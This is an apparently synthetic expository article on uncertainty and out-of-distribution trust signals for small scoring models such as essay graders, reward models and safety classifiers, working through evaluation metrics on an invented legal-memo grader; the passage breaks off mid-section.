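# Uncertainty, consistency and out-of-distribution signals from small scoring models

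## What small scoring models do and why new documents are a problem

A scoring model is a machine-learning model that takes a document and returns a number or a label, such as a grade for an essay, a quality rating for a web page, or a "safe" or "unsafe" tag for a chatbot's reply. Many of these models are small, which here means they have up to about 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). People use them where human scoring would be too slow or too expensive, so many of the scores are used without anyone checking them.

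That is tolerable while the documents resemble those in the training set. But a scoring model given a very different document still returns a score in the usual format, with no indication that anything is wrong. Developers therefore add trust signals, which are secondary outputs used to judge whether a particular score is reliable, such as a confidence value or the spread of repeated scores. Most of these signals come from the same model or the same training documents as the score, so they may also fail when the scores do.

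### The main kinds of scoring model

Text classifiers are the plainest kind. Developers take a general language network and fine-tune it, that is, continue its training on labelled examples of a single task. The FineWeb-Edu classifier, for instance, rates web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and builders of large language models use the ratings to decide which pages to train on. Its developers had Llama 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, rate 460,000 pages, and they built the classifier from those ratings, as *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes. The classifier itself has 110 million parameters. Its labels are second-hand, then, and possibly generous. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had master's students rate 100 pages by the same criteria, and the students came out 0.77 points below the large model on average. (The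 pages were ones on which the classifier had behaved oddly, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.)

Essay graders mark essays against a rubric. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) notes that graders in operational use, such as the Duolingo English Test's, are typically fine-tuned models. In a research example, *When Rubrics Change*, Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to read a school essay and a written rubric, write a short justification and then give a level from 0 to 4. Short-answer graders mark brief answers to factual questions. In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had a larger model, with 20 billion parameters, mark students' science answers as correct or incorrect, and it matched the human label 70.4 percent of the time.

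Reward models score a chatbot's answer to a prompt, and developers then train the chatbot towards answers that score highly. The training data are pairs of answers, one of them marked as better. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the usual model of preference, named after Bradley and Terry, is

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

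Only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt matters. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer would change nothing, so a reward of 3.2, unlike a grade of 82, has no meaning by itself. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models, of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 26 million pairs of answers. One with a billion parameters scores 89.9 percent on RewardBench, the standard benchmark, and 65.0 percent on JudgeBench, whose pairs come from harder tasks.

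Safety classifiers label what users type and what chatbots reply. Qwen (2025), the model-building team of the Chinese company Alibaba, released Qwen3Guard in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Text is "controversial" if its harmfulness depends on the context or on whose policy applies. To find examples, the team trained stricter and looser versions of the classifier and gave that label to texts that the versions labeled differently.

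Finally, one can prompt a small language model to act as a judge without training it for the task. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tried this with 16 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each judge saw a question, the reference answer and another model's solution, and had to decide whether the solution was correct. Qwen2.5-7B, limited to a ten-token verdict, was right 95.9 percent of the time on mathematics and 58.7 percent on general reasoning. Grading an essay is harder, since there is no reference answer to compare it with. In *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) prompted four models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters to grade 1,199 school essays. The best model's agreement with human marks was 0.388, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement between two human raters was 0.769, and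 a baseline that used only essay length scored 0.523.

### Why people use small ones

Small models are used mostly because there is so much text to score. Running the FineWeb-Edu classifier over 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) took 6,000 hours of processor time on H100 chips. Compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the 70-billion-parameter model that supplied the classifier's labels would have needed several hundred times as much. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) reports a similar job in which a 4-billion-parameter rater scored 322 million rows in about 72 hours on 32 processors.

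Speed matters when a user is waiting, as may happen when a safety classifier sits between the user and a chatbot. According to *RLBFF* (2025), 8-billion-parameter reward models take under a tenth of a second per task. The 4-billion-parameter classifier in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) took 76 milliseconds on a test with images and text. Faster models are not necessarily less accurate. *BELLS-O* (2026) compared systems for supervising chatbots and found no significant difference at content moderation between the leading specialised classifiers and the leading general-purpose models. The practical reason to prefer the specialised ones was their lower latency.

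Another reason for schools to use small models is that privacy rules may forbid sending pupils' writing to an outside company. Nguyen and colleagues ran everything on one consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, and scoring took under a second per essay when they asked for a single overall score. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) adds that a school can inspect a small open model and adapt it to its own teaching goals.

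Using a small scoring model means giving up breadth. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) concludes that specialised judge models should stay within the bounds of their specialisation. In practice, people sometimes use them outside those bounds, either because they don't know where the bounds are or because they have nothing better available.

### The memo grader

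Suppose a developer trains a one-billion-parameter model on school essays that teachers have marked from 0 to 100. It works well on new essays of the same sort. A law firm then uses it to grade its trainees' legal memos. Experienced lawyers could supply reference grades, but the firm would rather not pay for many. A score counts as wrong if it differs from the lawyers' grade by more than 10 points.

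This grader is invented, but Kumar and colleagues ran something like a mild version of the experiment. They had 500 essays by American school students, each marked under six critical-thinking rubrics, and they trained the grader on some rubrics and tested it on others. When both the essays and the rubric were new, it chose the correct one of five levels 39.9 percent of the time. When the training data included the test essays, marked only under the old rubrics, accuracy rose to 47.0 percent. Familiarity with the essays therefore added about seven percentage points, even with a new rubric. The change of rubric should not be blamed for all of the remaining error, because the task itself is hard. GPT-5, a far larger model with no training on this task, reached only 53.2 percent. Even the new documents in this experiment were school essays, like those used in training.

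*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) notes that relatively few studies of language-model graders have rigorously tested them even on essays about unseen topics, which any deployed grader will have to score.

### Three ways for documents to change

Let $x$ be a document and $y$ its correct score. The training documents follow some distribution $p(x)$, and the scoring rule $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that each score is correct given the text. Either the distribution or the scoring rule can be different for new documents.

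If $p(x)$ changes and the rule stays the same, statisticians speak of covariate shift; *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the standard definitions. The memos are a case of this if the firm only wants to know how clear and well organised they are, by the teachers' own rubric. A correct score exists, and it is the score the teachers would have given. The danger is that the grader learned a shortcut that happened to work on essays. Length is an obvious candidate, given how well the length-only baseline did above, and a good memo may be short. Style is another. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a large model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the manner of Wikipedia while keeping their information, and the FineWeb-Edu classifier's mean rating rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across three classifiers of this type, between 5 and a little over 7 percent of the pages moved from failing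 to passing at the usual threshold. (Automatic rewriting is noisy, as they admit, so these figures are approximate.)

Concept shift means that $p(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same text should now get a different score. A partner at the firm may care most about whether the memo finds the controlling case, and may mark down the rhetorical opening that a teacher would have praised. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of an article that is local news or world news depending on where the newspaper is. Safety policies differ in a similar way. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard can treat "controversial" as unsafe (strict) or safe (loose). On user prompts from the Aegis benchmark, its F1 score, a measure of detection accuracy out of 100, is 91.4 when strict and 76.0 when loose. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark the order reverses, with 68.8 when strict and 81.3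 when loose. Much of that reversal presumably comes from where each benchmark's makers drew the line between safe and unsafe.

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), on models that track students' learning, calls this kind of shift perhaps the hardest to adapt to, since $p(y \mid x)$ is what a supervised model is trained to estimate. If the documents stay the same and only the rule for labelling them changes, any signal computed from a document and the old model also stays the same, so detecting the shift requires target labels, meaning reference judgements on the new documents.

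The scale does not apply to some documents. Suppose a clerk uploads the firm's fee schedule along with the memos, and the grader returns 34. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semantic shift" for the parallel case in classification, where a model that can only answer "cat" or "dog" receives a picture of an airplane. The rubrics of Kumar and colleagues include a "Not Applicable" level for such cases, but a scale from 0 to 100 has no equivalent. Strictly, the 34 is not wrong, because there is no reference grade to compare it with. Anyone testing a trust signal therefore has to decide in advance how to count scores on these documents, and counting them all as wrong seems the sensible choice.

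Real collections combine these differences. The firm's memos are new text, the partners' standards differ from the teachers', and a few files are not memos. The proportion of good work to bad may also differ (label shift).

### Two sources of uncertainty

Some uncertainty, called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from the document itself. Two careful lawyers might give the same memo 60 and 80 because it answers an ambiguous question in a defensible way, and more training won't teach the grader which score is right. Cong and colleagues estimated this uncertainty for short answers by grouping answers with similar meanings and checking how mixed the human labels were within each group. If near-identical answers were labeled both "correct" and "incorrect", they treated any new answer close to that group as ambiguous.

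Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little relevant training data, and more of that data would reduce it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mainly on English and then applied to a language with few written resources. Reward models have too few human preference judgements to train on (*RewardUQ*, 2026), and the memo grader has too few memos.

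The line between the two depends on what information is included. A coin toss counts as pure chance until somebody measures the coin's physical state, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out. Likewise, the two lawyers might agree if they and the grader could read the client's original question. Definitions of the epistemic part also conflict, as *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) explains. Suppose training has left only two candidate graders, which score the same memo 40 and 90, each with complete certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if measured by disagreement, but close to zero if measured by the number of candidates remaining. Under another definition, it depends on how far the memo is from well-covered training data, which cannot be determined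 from the two candidates.

### Unfamiliar, unsure, wrong

A trust signal may be used to judge whether the document is unfamiliar (unlike the training documents), whether the model is unsure (its probabilities spread over widely different scores), or whether the score is wrong. People often confuse these three questions, and the memo grader shows why they should not.

| Document | Grader's score | Reference score | Unfamiliar | Unsure | Wrong |
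|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, well-organised memo on a tenancy dispute | 81 | 78 | yes | no | no |
| School essay with a fine argument and dreadful spelling | 68 | 70 | no | yes | no |
| Fluent school essay that answers a different question from the one set | 86 | 40 | no | no | yes |
| Polished memo that rests on an overruled case | 88 | 35 | yes | no | yes |

The uncertainty about the misspelt essay is aleatoric, because teachers in the training set gave such essays anything from 50 to 85. The grader's probabilities are spread over that range, and the middle happens to be about right. The polished memo is more worrying because a check on the grader's confidence would let it through. A check on familiarity would stop it, but would also stop the tenancy memo, which is good.

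Li and colleagues argue that an input being unfamiliar to a model is different from the model being unsure about it. They mostly study image classifiers, but their argument about epistemic uncertainty also applies to the memo grader. If it were trained on ten million essays instead of ten thousand, the uncertainty about its parameters would shrink towards zero, but legal memos would be just as unfamiliar to it. They also tested BART, a language model with under half a billion parameters, which they had trained to label how one sentence bears on another. At a confidence threshold that kept 95 percent of the familiar sentence pairs, more than 95 percent of the pairs from another dataset, SNLI, also passed, so the threshold was useless for detecting unfamiliar text. But SNLI uses the same labels as the training data, so BART may often have been confident and correct, in which case letting those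 pairs through was not a mistake.

The main families of signal differ in how they detect a score that may be wrong. Score probabilities give a confidence value directly, as the probability the model assigns to the score it returns. Stated confidence is a number that a language model writes next to its score when the prompt asks for one. Repeated scoring runs the same document through the model several times, with some randomness or a change to the prompt that shouldn't affect the score, and measures how far the scores spread. An ensemble compares the scores of several models, or several variants of one, and treats disagreement as a warning. Distance methods measure how far the document lies from the training documents in the model's internal representation, without using the score. Error predictors are trained on past cases where somebody checked the score, and predict whether a new score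 is wrong.

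## How a trust signal is tested

A good trust signal ranks wrong scores below right ones. If the signal is a confidence value, it should also match how often the scores are right, so about 80 percent of the scores with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. A signal can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other, so researchers test them separately. Both tests need documents with reference scores and a rule, fixed in advance, for when a score is wrong.

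Suppose the memo grader scores ten memos and gives each score a confidence, meaning the probability that the score is within 10 points of the lawyers' grade. The table lists the memos from highest to lowest confidence. The last column gives the share of wrong scores among the memos down to that row.

| Memo | Confidence | Points off | Score | Error rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 3 | right | 0% |
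| 2 | 0.95 | 6 | right | 0% |
| 3 | 0.93 | 12 | wrong | 33% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 2 | right | 25% |
| 5 | 0.85 | 8 | right | 20% |
| 6 | 0.80 | 4 | right | 17% |
| 7 | 0.70 | 25 | wrong | 29% |
| 8 | 0.65 | 9 | right | 25% |
| 9 | 0.60 | 16 | wrong | 33% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 7 | right | 30% |

### Ranking wrong scores below right ones

The usual measure of error detection is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pick one right score and one wrong score at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence $c$, with ties counting half:

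$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}}).$$

Pairing each of the seven right scores with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 pairs. The right score ranks higher in 13 of them (two against memo 3, five against memo 7 and six against memo 9), so AUROC is 13/21, or 0.62. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average and a perfect one gives 1.

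Ten memos are too few for a reliable test. If the confidences were random, AUROC on a set like this would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.21. Real test sets can be small too. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) tested signals for panels of language models that choose between two options. Over five trials, the AUROC of its own method had a standard deviation of 0.007 on a benchmark with 3,465 test items and 0.070 on one with 40.

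AUROC also doesn't show which errors a signal catches. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared three uncertainty measures for a 32-billion-parameter model that answered questions. They listed the tenth of the questions that each measure rated most uncertain. For any two lists, only 8 to 22 percent of the questions on at least one list were on both.

FPR@95 is the false-positive rate at a 95 percent true-positive rate. If right scores are the positive cases, the threshold is set so that 95 percent of them pass, and FPR@95 is the share of wrong scores that also pass. With seven right scores, "95 percent" means all seven, so the threshold drops to 0.55, all three wrong scores pass, and FPR@95 is 100 percent. Some people treat the errors as the positive cases instead. The threshold then has to catch all three errors, which means flagging everything from memo 3 down, including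 five of the seven right scores, and FPR@95 is 71 percent. A reported figure means little unless readers know which convention it follows. Under either convention, the result depends on the few hardest cases, here a single memo.

### Errors among the accepted scores

The law firm will probably ask something more practical, namely how many errors remain if it accepts only the scores above some confidence threshold $t$. Let $w_i$ be 1 if score $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

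$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge t], \qquad \text{selective risk}(t) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[c_i \ge t]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge t]}.$$

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk, the last column of the table, against coverage. Accepting all ten scores gives an error rate of 30 percent, and accepting only the most trusted half gives 20 percent. Ba and colleagues report the error rate at half coverage as Err@50. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of the last column, 0.212. Ranking the scores at random would give an AURC of 0.30 on average, and ranking them perfectly would give 0.065.

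AURC gives great weight to confident errors, because an error near the top of the list raises the error rate in every row below it, and raises it most where few scores have been accepted. Memo 3 accounts for 0.143 of the 0.212, about two thirds. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found a case among image classifiers where this reversed a comparison: AURC preferred the system that was both less accurate and worse at ranking its errors. A few confident errors had decided the matter, and the images behind them were ambiguous or mislabelled. They propose dividing the accepted errors by all documents instead of by the accepted ones. The area under that curve, AUGRC, is then

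$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is accuracy. For the ten memos it is 0.125. On five of their six datasets, the change of measure altered which three of 13 signals came out on top.

Selective risk depends on the quality of both the signal and the scorer, so it can mislead when people compare models. Suppose a rival grader is right 90 percent of the time and uses a random number as its confidence. Its expected error rate at half coverage is 10 percent, against 20 percent for the memo grader, although its signal is worthless. Measuring the distance from the best possible curve doesn't fix the comparison here. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives that curve. With perfect ranking, a scorer of accuracy $a$ makes no errors up to coverage $a$, and beyond that its accuracy at coverage $c$ is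 $a/c$. The area between the actual and ideal curves is 0.147 for the memo grader and only 0.09 for the rival (on ten documents), so the rival still looks better. Traub and colleagues likewise note that this "excess" area still depends on accuracy.

The firm should arguably still buy the rival, since it wants few errors and doesn't care where they are avoided. Someone choosing between signals should look at AUROC alongside each scorer's accuracy.

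### Whether a confidence of 0.8 means 80 percent

The mean confidence over the ten memos is 0.79 and the accuracy is 0.70, so the grader is overconfident by about nine points on average. An average can hide errors in opposite directions, and so expected calibration error (ECE) makes the comparison within groups. Sort the scores into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

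where acc is the share of right scores in the bin and conf is its mean confidence. The answer depends on the bins, and for ten memos it depends on them absurdly:

| Bins | ECE |
|---|---|
| One bin for everything | 0.091 |
| Width 0.1, with edge values such as 0.70 in the lower bin | 0.181 |
| Width 0.1, with edge values in the upper bin | 0.251 |
| One memo per bin | 0.355 |

Larger samples reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) recomputed one model's error on 1,065 items under five binning rules and got values from 0.133 to 0.156. Under every rule, though, the original confidences scored worst, and the same one of two recalibration methods scored best. Stated confidences are harder to bin because they cluster on a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested the large model GPT-5.2 on multiple-choice questions and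 found that ECE differed by up to about 13 percent between 10 and 20 bins. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), a squared form of binned error has a statistical bias that becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the sample. These results suggest that small differences in ECE are less trustworthy than large ones, and that ECE shouldn't be trusted at all on a few dozen documents.

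There is a worse problem. A signal that gave every memo a confidence of 0.70 would have an ECE of zero and would be useless for finding errors. The Brier score partly guards against this. With $r_i = 1$ for a right score and 0 for a wrong one,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - r_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. The ten confidences get 0.212 and the constant 0.70 gets 0.210, so by this measure the grader's confidences are slightly worse than no signal at all. Their overconfidence has cancelled the benefit of their weak ranking. Up to small binning effects, the Brier score splits into

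$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + a(1-a).$$

Reliability here is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. Resolution is how much accuracy varies between confidence levels. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) shows the constant-forecast problem in real data from 842 questions that language models answered, with a base rate of 28 percent. Stated confidence had a low ECE (0.033 with ten bins), mostly because it stayed near that base rate. Agreement between repeated answers had twice the resolution of stated confidence and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

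The Kuiper statistic avoids bins altogether. Sort the documents from least to most confident, and keep a running total of right scores minus confidence. The statistic is the largest gap between any two values of that total, counting the zero it starts from:

$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(r_j - c_j), \qquad C_0 = 0, \qquad \text{Kuiper} = \max_{0\le i<k\le n} |C_k - C_i|.$$

For the memos, the total rises to 0.045 after memo 10 and later falls to −0.098 after memo 3, so the statistic is the difference between them, 0.143. This is the largest net miscalibration over any unbroken run of documents. Here the run is memos 3 to 9, whose confidences add up to 5.43 although only four of their scores are right.

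Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, recommend cumulative measures of this kind because they have no bins that an analyst could choose to manipulate the result. They also show that, for a perfectly calibrated model and a large sample, chance alone produces an expected value of about $1.60\sqrt{\sum_i c_i(1-c_i)}/n$. With these confidences that comes to 0.19, more than the 0.143 observed, so the ten memos are no evidence of miscalibration, though the formula is only a rough guide for so few. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, use a version that multiplies each term by the confidence, so that errors made at high confidence count for more. It gives 0.111 for the memos.

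Calibration also depends on how hard the test set is. A judge that gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated on any test set where it is right 95 percent of the time. Radharapu and colleagues found this effect in judges with at least 8 billion parameters that compared pairs of answers. For one 8-billion-parameter judge, the Kuiper statistic of stated confidence was 0.274 on the difficult JudgeBench and 0.009 on the easier RewardBench. They attribute the good result to the judge's higher accuracy on RewardBench, which makes overconfidence look like calibration. If a firm's grader is well calibrated on school essays, that is little evidence that it will be well calibrated on memos, where it will presumably be wrong more often.

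### Why rescaling leaves the ranking alone

Developers often correct confidence values by passing them through a function $g$. If $g$ is strictly increasing, then $g(c) > g(c')$ exactly when $c > c'$, so the values keep their order, including in all 21 pairs. AUROC and the risk-coverage curve depend only on that order, so neither changes. Calibration can change a great deal because it depends on the values themselves.

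Temperature scaling is a common choice of $g$. It divides the log-odds of the confidence by a constant $T$:

$$g(c) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{c}{1-c}\right).$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls confidences towards 0.5, and a $T$ below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. Applied to the ten memos, it gives:

| Rescaling | Mean confidence | Brier score | AUROC | Error at half coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
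| None | 0.79 | 0.212 | 0.62 | 20% |
| $T = 2$ | 0.69 | 0.200 | 0.62 | 20% |
| $T = 1/2$ | 0.88 | 0.240 | 0.62 | 20% |

Accuracy is 0.70 in every row, so $T=2$ nearly removes the overconfidence and $T=1/2$ doubles it. Similarly, in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), an audit of small judges, temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.393 to 0.281 but left AUROC at 0.611.

The rule does not cover a $g$ with flat stretches, which creates ties, or a separate $g$ for each type of document, which can reorder documents of different types. The firm also has to choose its threshold again after rescaling. If it accepts every score with a confidence of at least 0.8, it accepts six memos before rescaling with $T=2$ and two afterwards. Still, Rabanser and Papernot conclude that increasing rescalings do little for selective prediction, and that real improvement needs a signal that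 puts the documents in a better order. A paper may therefore report better calibration for a signal that is no better at finding errors.

### Scores on a numerical scale

Whether a grade from 0 to 100 counts as wrong depends on the tolerance, and the AUROC changes with it. Using the points-off column, the same ten confidences have an AUROC of 0.76 at a tolerance of 5 points, 0.62 at 10, 0.81 at 15 and 0.67 at 20. Much of this variation comes from having only ten memos, but larger tests have the same problem. Chen and colleagues point out that the ranking of uncertainty methods becomes unstable when researchers vary the threshold for counting a generated answer as correct.

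The tolerance should therefore depend on how the scores will be used. For example, it could be the smallest difference that would change what the firm does with a trainee. It should not be much smaller than the usual disagreement between two lawyers, or the test will count human disagreement as machine error. Reporting results at two or three tolerances takes little extra work and guards against a badly chosen one.

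Correlating the signal with the absolute error avoids the need for a tolerance. Spearman's rank correlation suits this because a spread or a distance need not be in the same units as the grade. For the memos, the rank correlation between low confidence and points off is 0.49. But this measure counts swapping errors of 2 and 3 points as much as swapping errors of 16 and 25, though the firm would consider the second swap more serious.

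Other graders return an interval, such as "between 66 and 96". The natural test is interval coverage, the share of reference grades that fall inside their intervals (unrelated to coverage in the earlier sense). If the memo grader attached ±15 points to every grade, its intervals would contain eight of the ten reference grades, the correct share for an 80 percent interval. But every interval would have the same width, so the intervals wouldn't help decide which memos to check. Interval coverage should be reported with the average width, because an interval from 0 to 100 would always contain the reference grade. Ideally, the report would also check that wider intervals go with larger errors. Interval coverage should also be broken down by document type. In a collection that is 90 percent essays, 93 percent coverage on essays and 63 percent on memos average to 90 percent, which hides the lower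 coverage on memos.

Only differences between rewards are meaningful, so a reward model's intervals can't be checked against a reference grade. *RewardUQ* tests pairs of answers instead. Suppose the preferred answer has a reward of 3.2 ± 0.5 and the other has 2.0 ± 0.4. The intervals don't overlap and the order is right, so the pair counts as "confident true". Non-overlapping intervals in the wrong order count as "confident false", and overlapping ones count as unconfident. The intervals also imply bounds on the probability that people prefer the first answer, here from $\sigma(2.7-2.4)=0.57$ to $\sigma(3.7-1.6)=0.89$. A bound calibration error penalises bounds when the actual frequency falls outside them. Very wide intervals would score perfectly on this measure, so it has to be reported with the confident-true rate.

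### Foreign documents and wrong scores

AUROC and FPR@95 are also the standard measures for OOD detection, where the signal has to separate out-of-distribution documents from in-distribution ones. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) defines AUROC this way. A reader can easily mistake an OOD result such as "AUROC 0.95" for evidence of how well the signal detects errors.

Suppose rows 1 to 5 of the table were school essays and rows 6 to 10 were memos. Every essay would have a higher confidence than every memo, so the signal would detect memos with an AUROC of 1. Its AUROC for detecting wrong scores would still be 0.62.

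The OOD test is still reasonable as a supplement. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, recommend it as one of several extra tests for models that generate text, because it gives the tester a controllable target, while labels for correct answers are often unreliable. Li and colleagues, however, object that distance from the training data, like uncertainty, is a poor measure of whether an input is foreign.

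Even the labels "foreign" and "familiar" can be wrong. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a class from the training data in the "foreign" half of a benchmark, and AUROC rose from 0.326 to 0.911 once the protocol removed this flaw. Foreign images can also turn up in familiar data. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collected 655 images from the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection, that belong to none of its classes. No detector tested on them got FPR@95 below 51 percent, and the best supervised methods did 3.8 times worse than on an earlier benchmark. Detection results apparently depend heavily on how obviously foreign the foreign examples are.

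### Errors in the reference scores

If the lawyers made a mistake on memo 3 and the grader was right, AUROC rises from 0.62 to 0.81 and AURC falls from 0.212 to 0.069. In larger samples, random mistakes mostly make every signal look worse. Ielanskyi and colleagues give a formula for labels that flip at random with probability $p$:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1-2p)\,\text{AUROC} + p.$$

If one in ten of the labels marking scores as right or wrong is flipped, a true AUROC of 0.90 drops to 0.82 when right and wrong scores are about equally common. The drop is much larger when errors are rare, so signals are hardest to test on good scoring models. If only 5 percent of scores are really wrong, flipping a tenth of the labels lowers 0.90 to about 0.63, because most of the scores labelled wrong are then labelling mistakes.

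Random flips don't change the order of the signals in a large sample, but systematic mistakes can. In tests where language models answered questions, Ielanskyi and colleagues searched for the automatic marking rule that made each of 14 signals look best. One signal, the probability of the least likely token in the answer, was among the best three in 12.5 percent of cases under their reference marking and in 50 percent under the most favourable rule. A researcher who tries several rules and publishes one could produce such a result unintentionally.

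The way answers are marked also affects some measures more than others. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) replaced a word-overlap rule with a 3-billion-parameter judge on 790 questions, and the share of answers marked correct rose from 25.9 to 54.6 percent. AUROC rose only from 0.571 to 0.599, a change well within the uncertainty of either figure. But a mean confidence of 0.5 would have been far too high under the old labels and slightly too low under the new ones, so any claim about calibration would have depended on how the answers were marked.

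Reference labels are probably least reliable for long documents. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) compared automatic marking with one human's preferences, using 50 pairs per dataset, and found correctness much harder to determine for long answers than for short ones. The sensible approach for the memos is to have two or more lawyers grade each one independently, then compute AUROC against each lawyer's grades and average the results. Ielanskyi and colleagues do the same with automatic judges, and using four roughly halved the standard deviation of the estimates.

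### When length drives both the signal and the label

Systematic marking mistakes do most harm when the trust signal shares their cause. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows this for answer length, using eight signals on four language models that answered questions. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers look more uncertain. Several popular marking rules based on word overlap also mark long answers down, even correct ones. The signal then seems to detect errors partly because both it and the marking rule depend on length. Under those rules, answer length alone was competitive as a trust signal. It ranked last when a language model did the marking, which was the method that agreed best with human annotators on 450 samples.

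Dividing an uncertainty score by the length of the output does not reliably correct for length. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) found that two measures designed to correct for length overcorrected, so that uncertainty fell as the output grew. It tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on translation, mathematics and summarising.

A grader usually outputs only a few tokens, so for scoring models the concern is the length of the document. The memo grader might be less confident about long memos, and tired lawyers might grade those memos carelessly. Its confidence would then seem to predict its own errors when the errors are really the lawyers'. Or long memos might truly be harder to grade, in which case the signal is useful, but a word count might work as well and takes almost no computation. The firm can check whether confidence adds anything to length by testing word count as a rival signal and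 computing AUROC separately for short and long memos. Neither check will detect careless grading of long memos, so the firm also needs a second, careful set of grades for at least some of them.

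## Confidence read from the score probabilities

When a scoring model chooses among a fixed set of scores, it computes a probability for each and usually returns the most likely score. Developers often discard the other probabilities. Keeping them takes almost no extra computation, so confidence values built from them need the least computation of any signal for judging whether to trust a score.

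Some scoring models, such as reward models, output a single number directly and have no such probabilities. But the rewards for two answers to the same prompt imply a probability. With rewards of 3.2 and 2.0, the Bradley–Terry formula gives $\sigma(1.2)=0.77$ as the chance that people prefer the first answer. This is confidence only in the comparison, and both answers could still be bad.

### What one pass provides

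Just before its output, the model has a raw number $z_k$, called a logit, for each possible score $k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two largest probabilities, the usual signals are

$$\text{top probability} = p_{(1)}, \qquad \text{margin} = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)},$$

$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k, \qquad \text{energy} = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

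A trustworthy score should have a high top probability, a wide margin, low entropy and low energy.

Suppose a grader marks essays from 1 to 5, and for one essay it assigns a probability of 0.5 to "3", 0.4 to "4" and 0.1 to "1".

| Quantity | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.5 | If the grader is well calibrated, "3" is exactly right half the time |
| Margin | 0.1 | "3" and "4" are nearly tied |
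| Entropy | 0.94 | Considerable doubt (0 is certainty, and an even spread over five scores gives 1.61) |
| Probability-weighted score | 3.2 | The average grade, pulled up by "4" and down by "1" |

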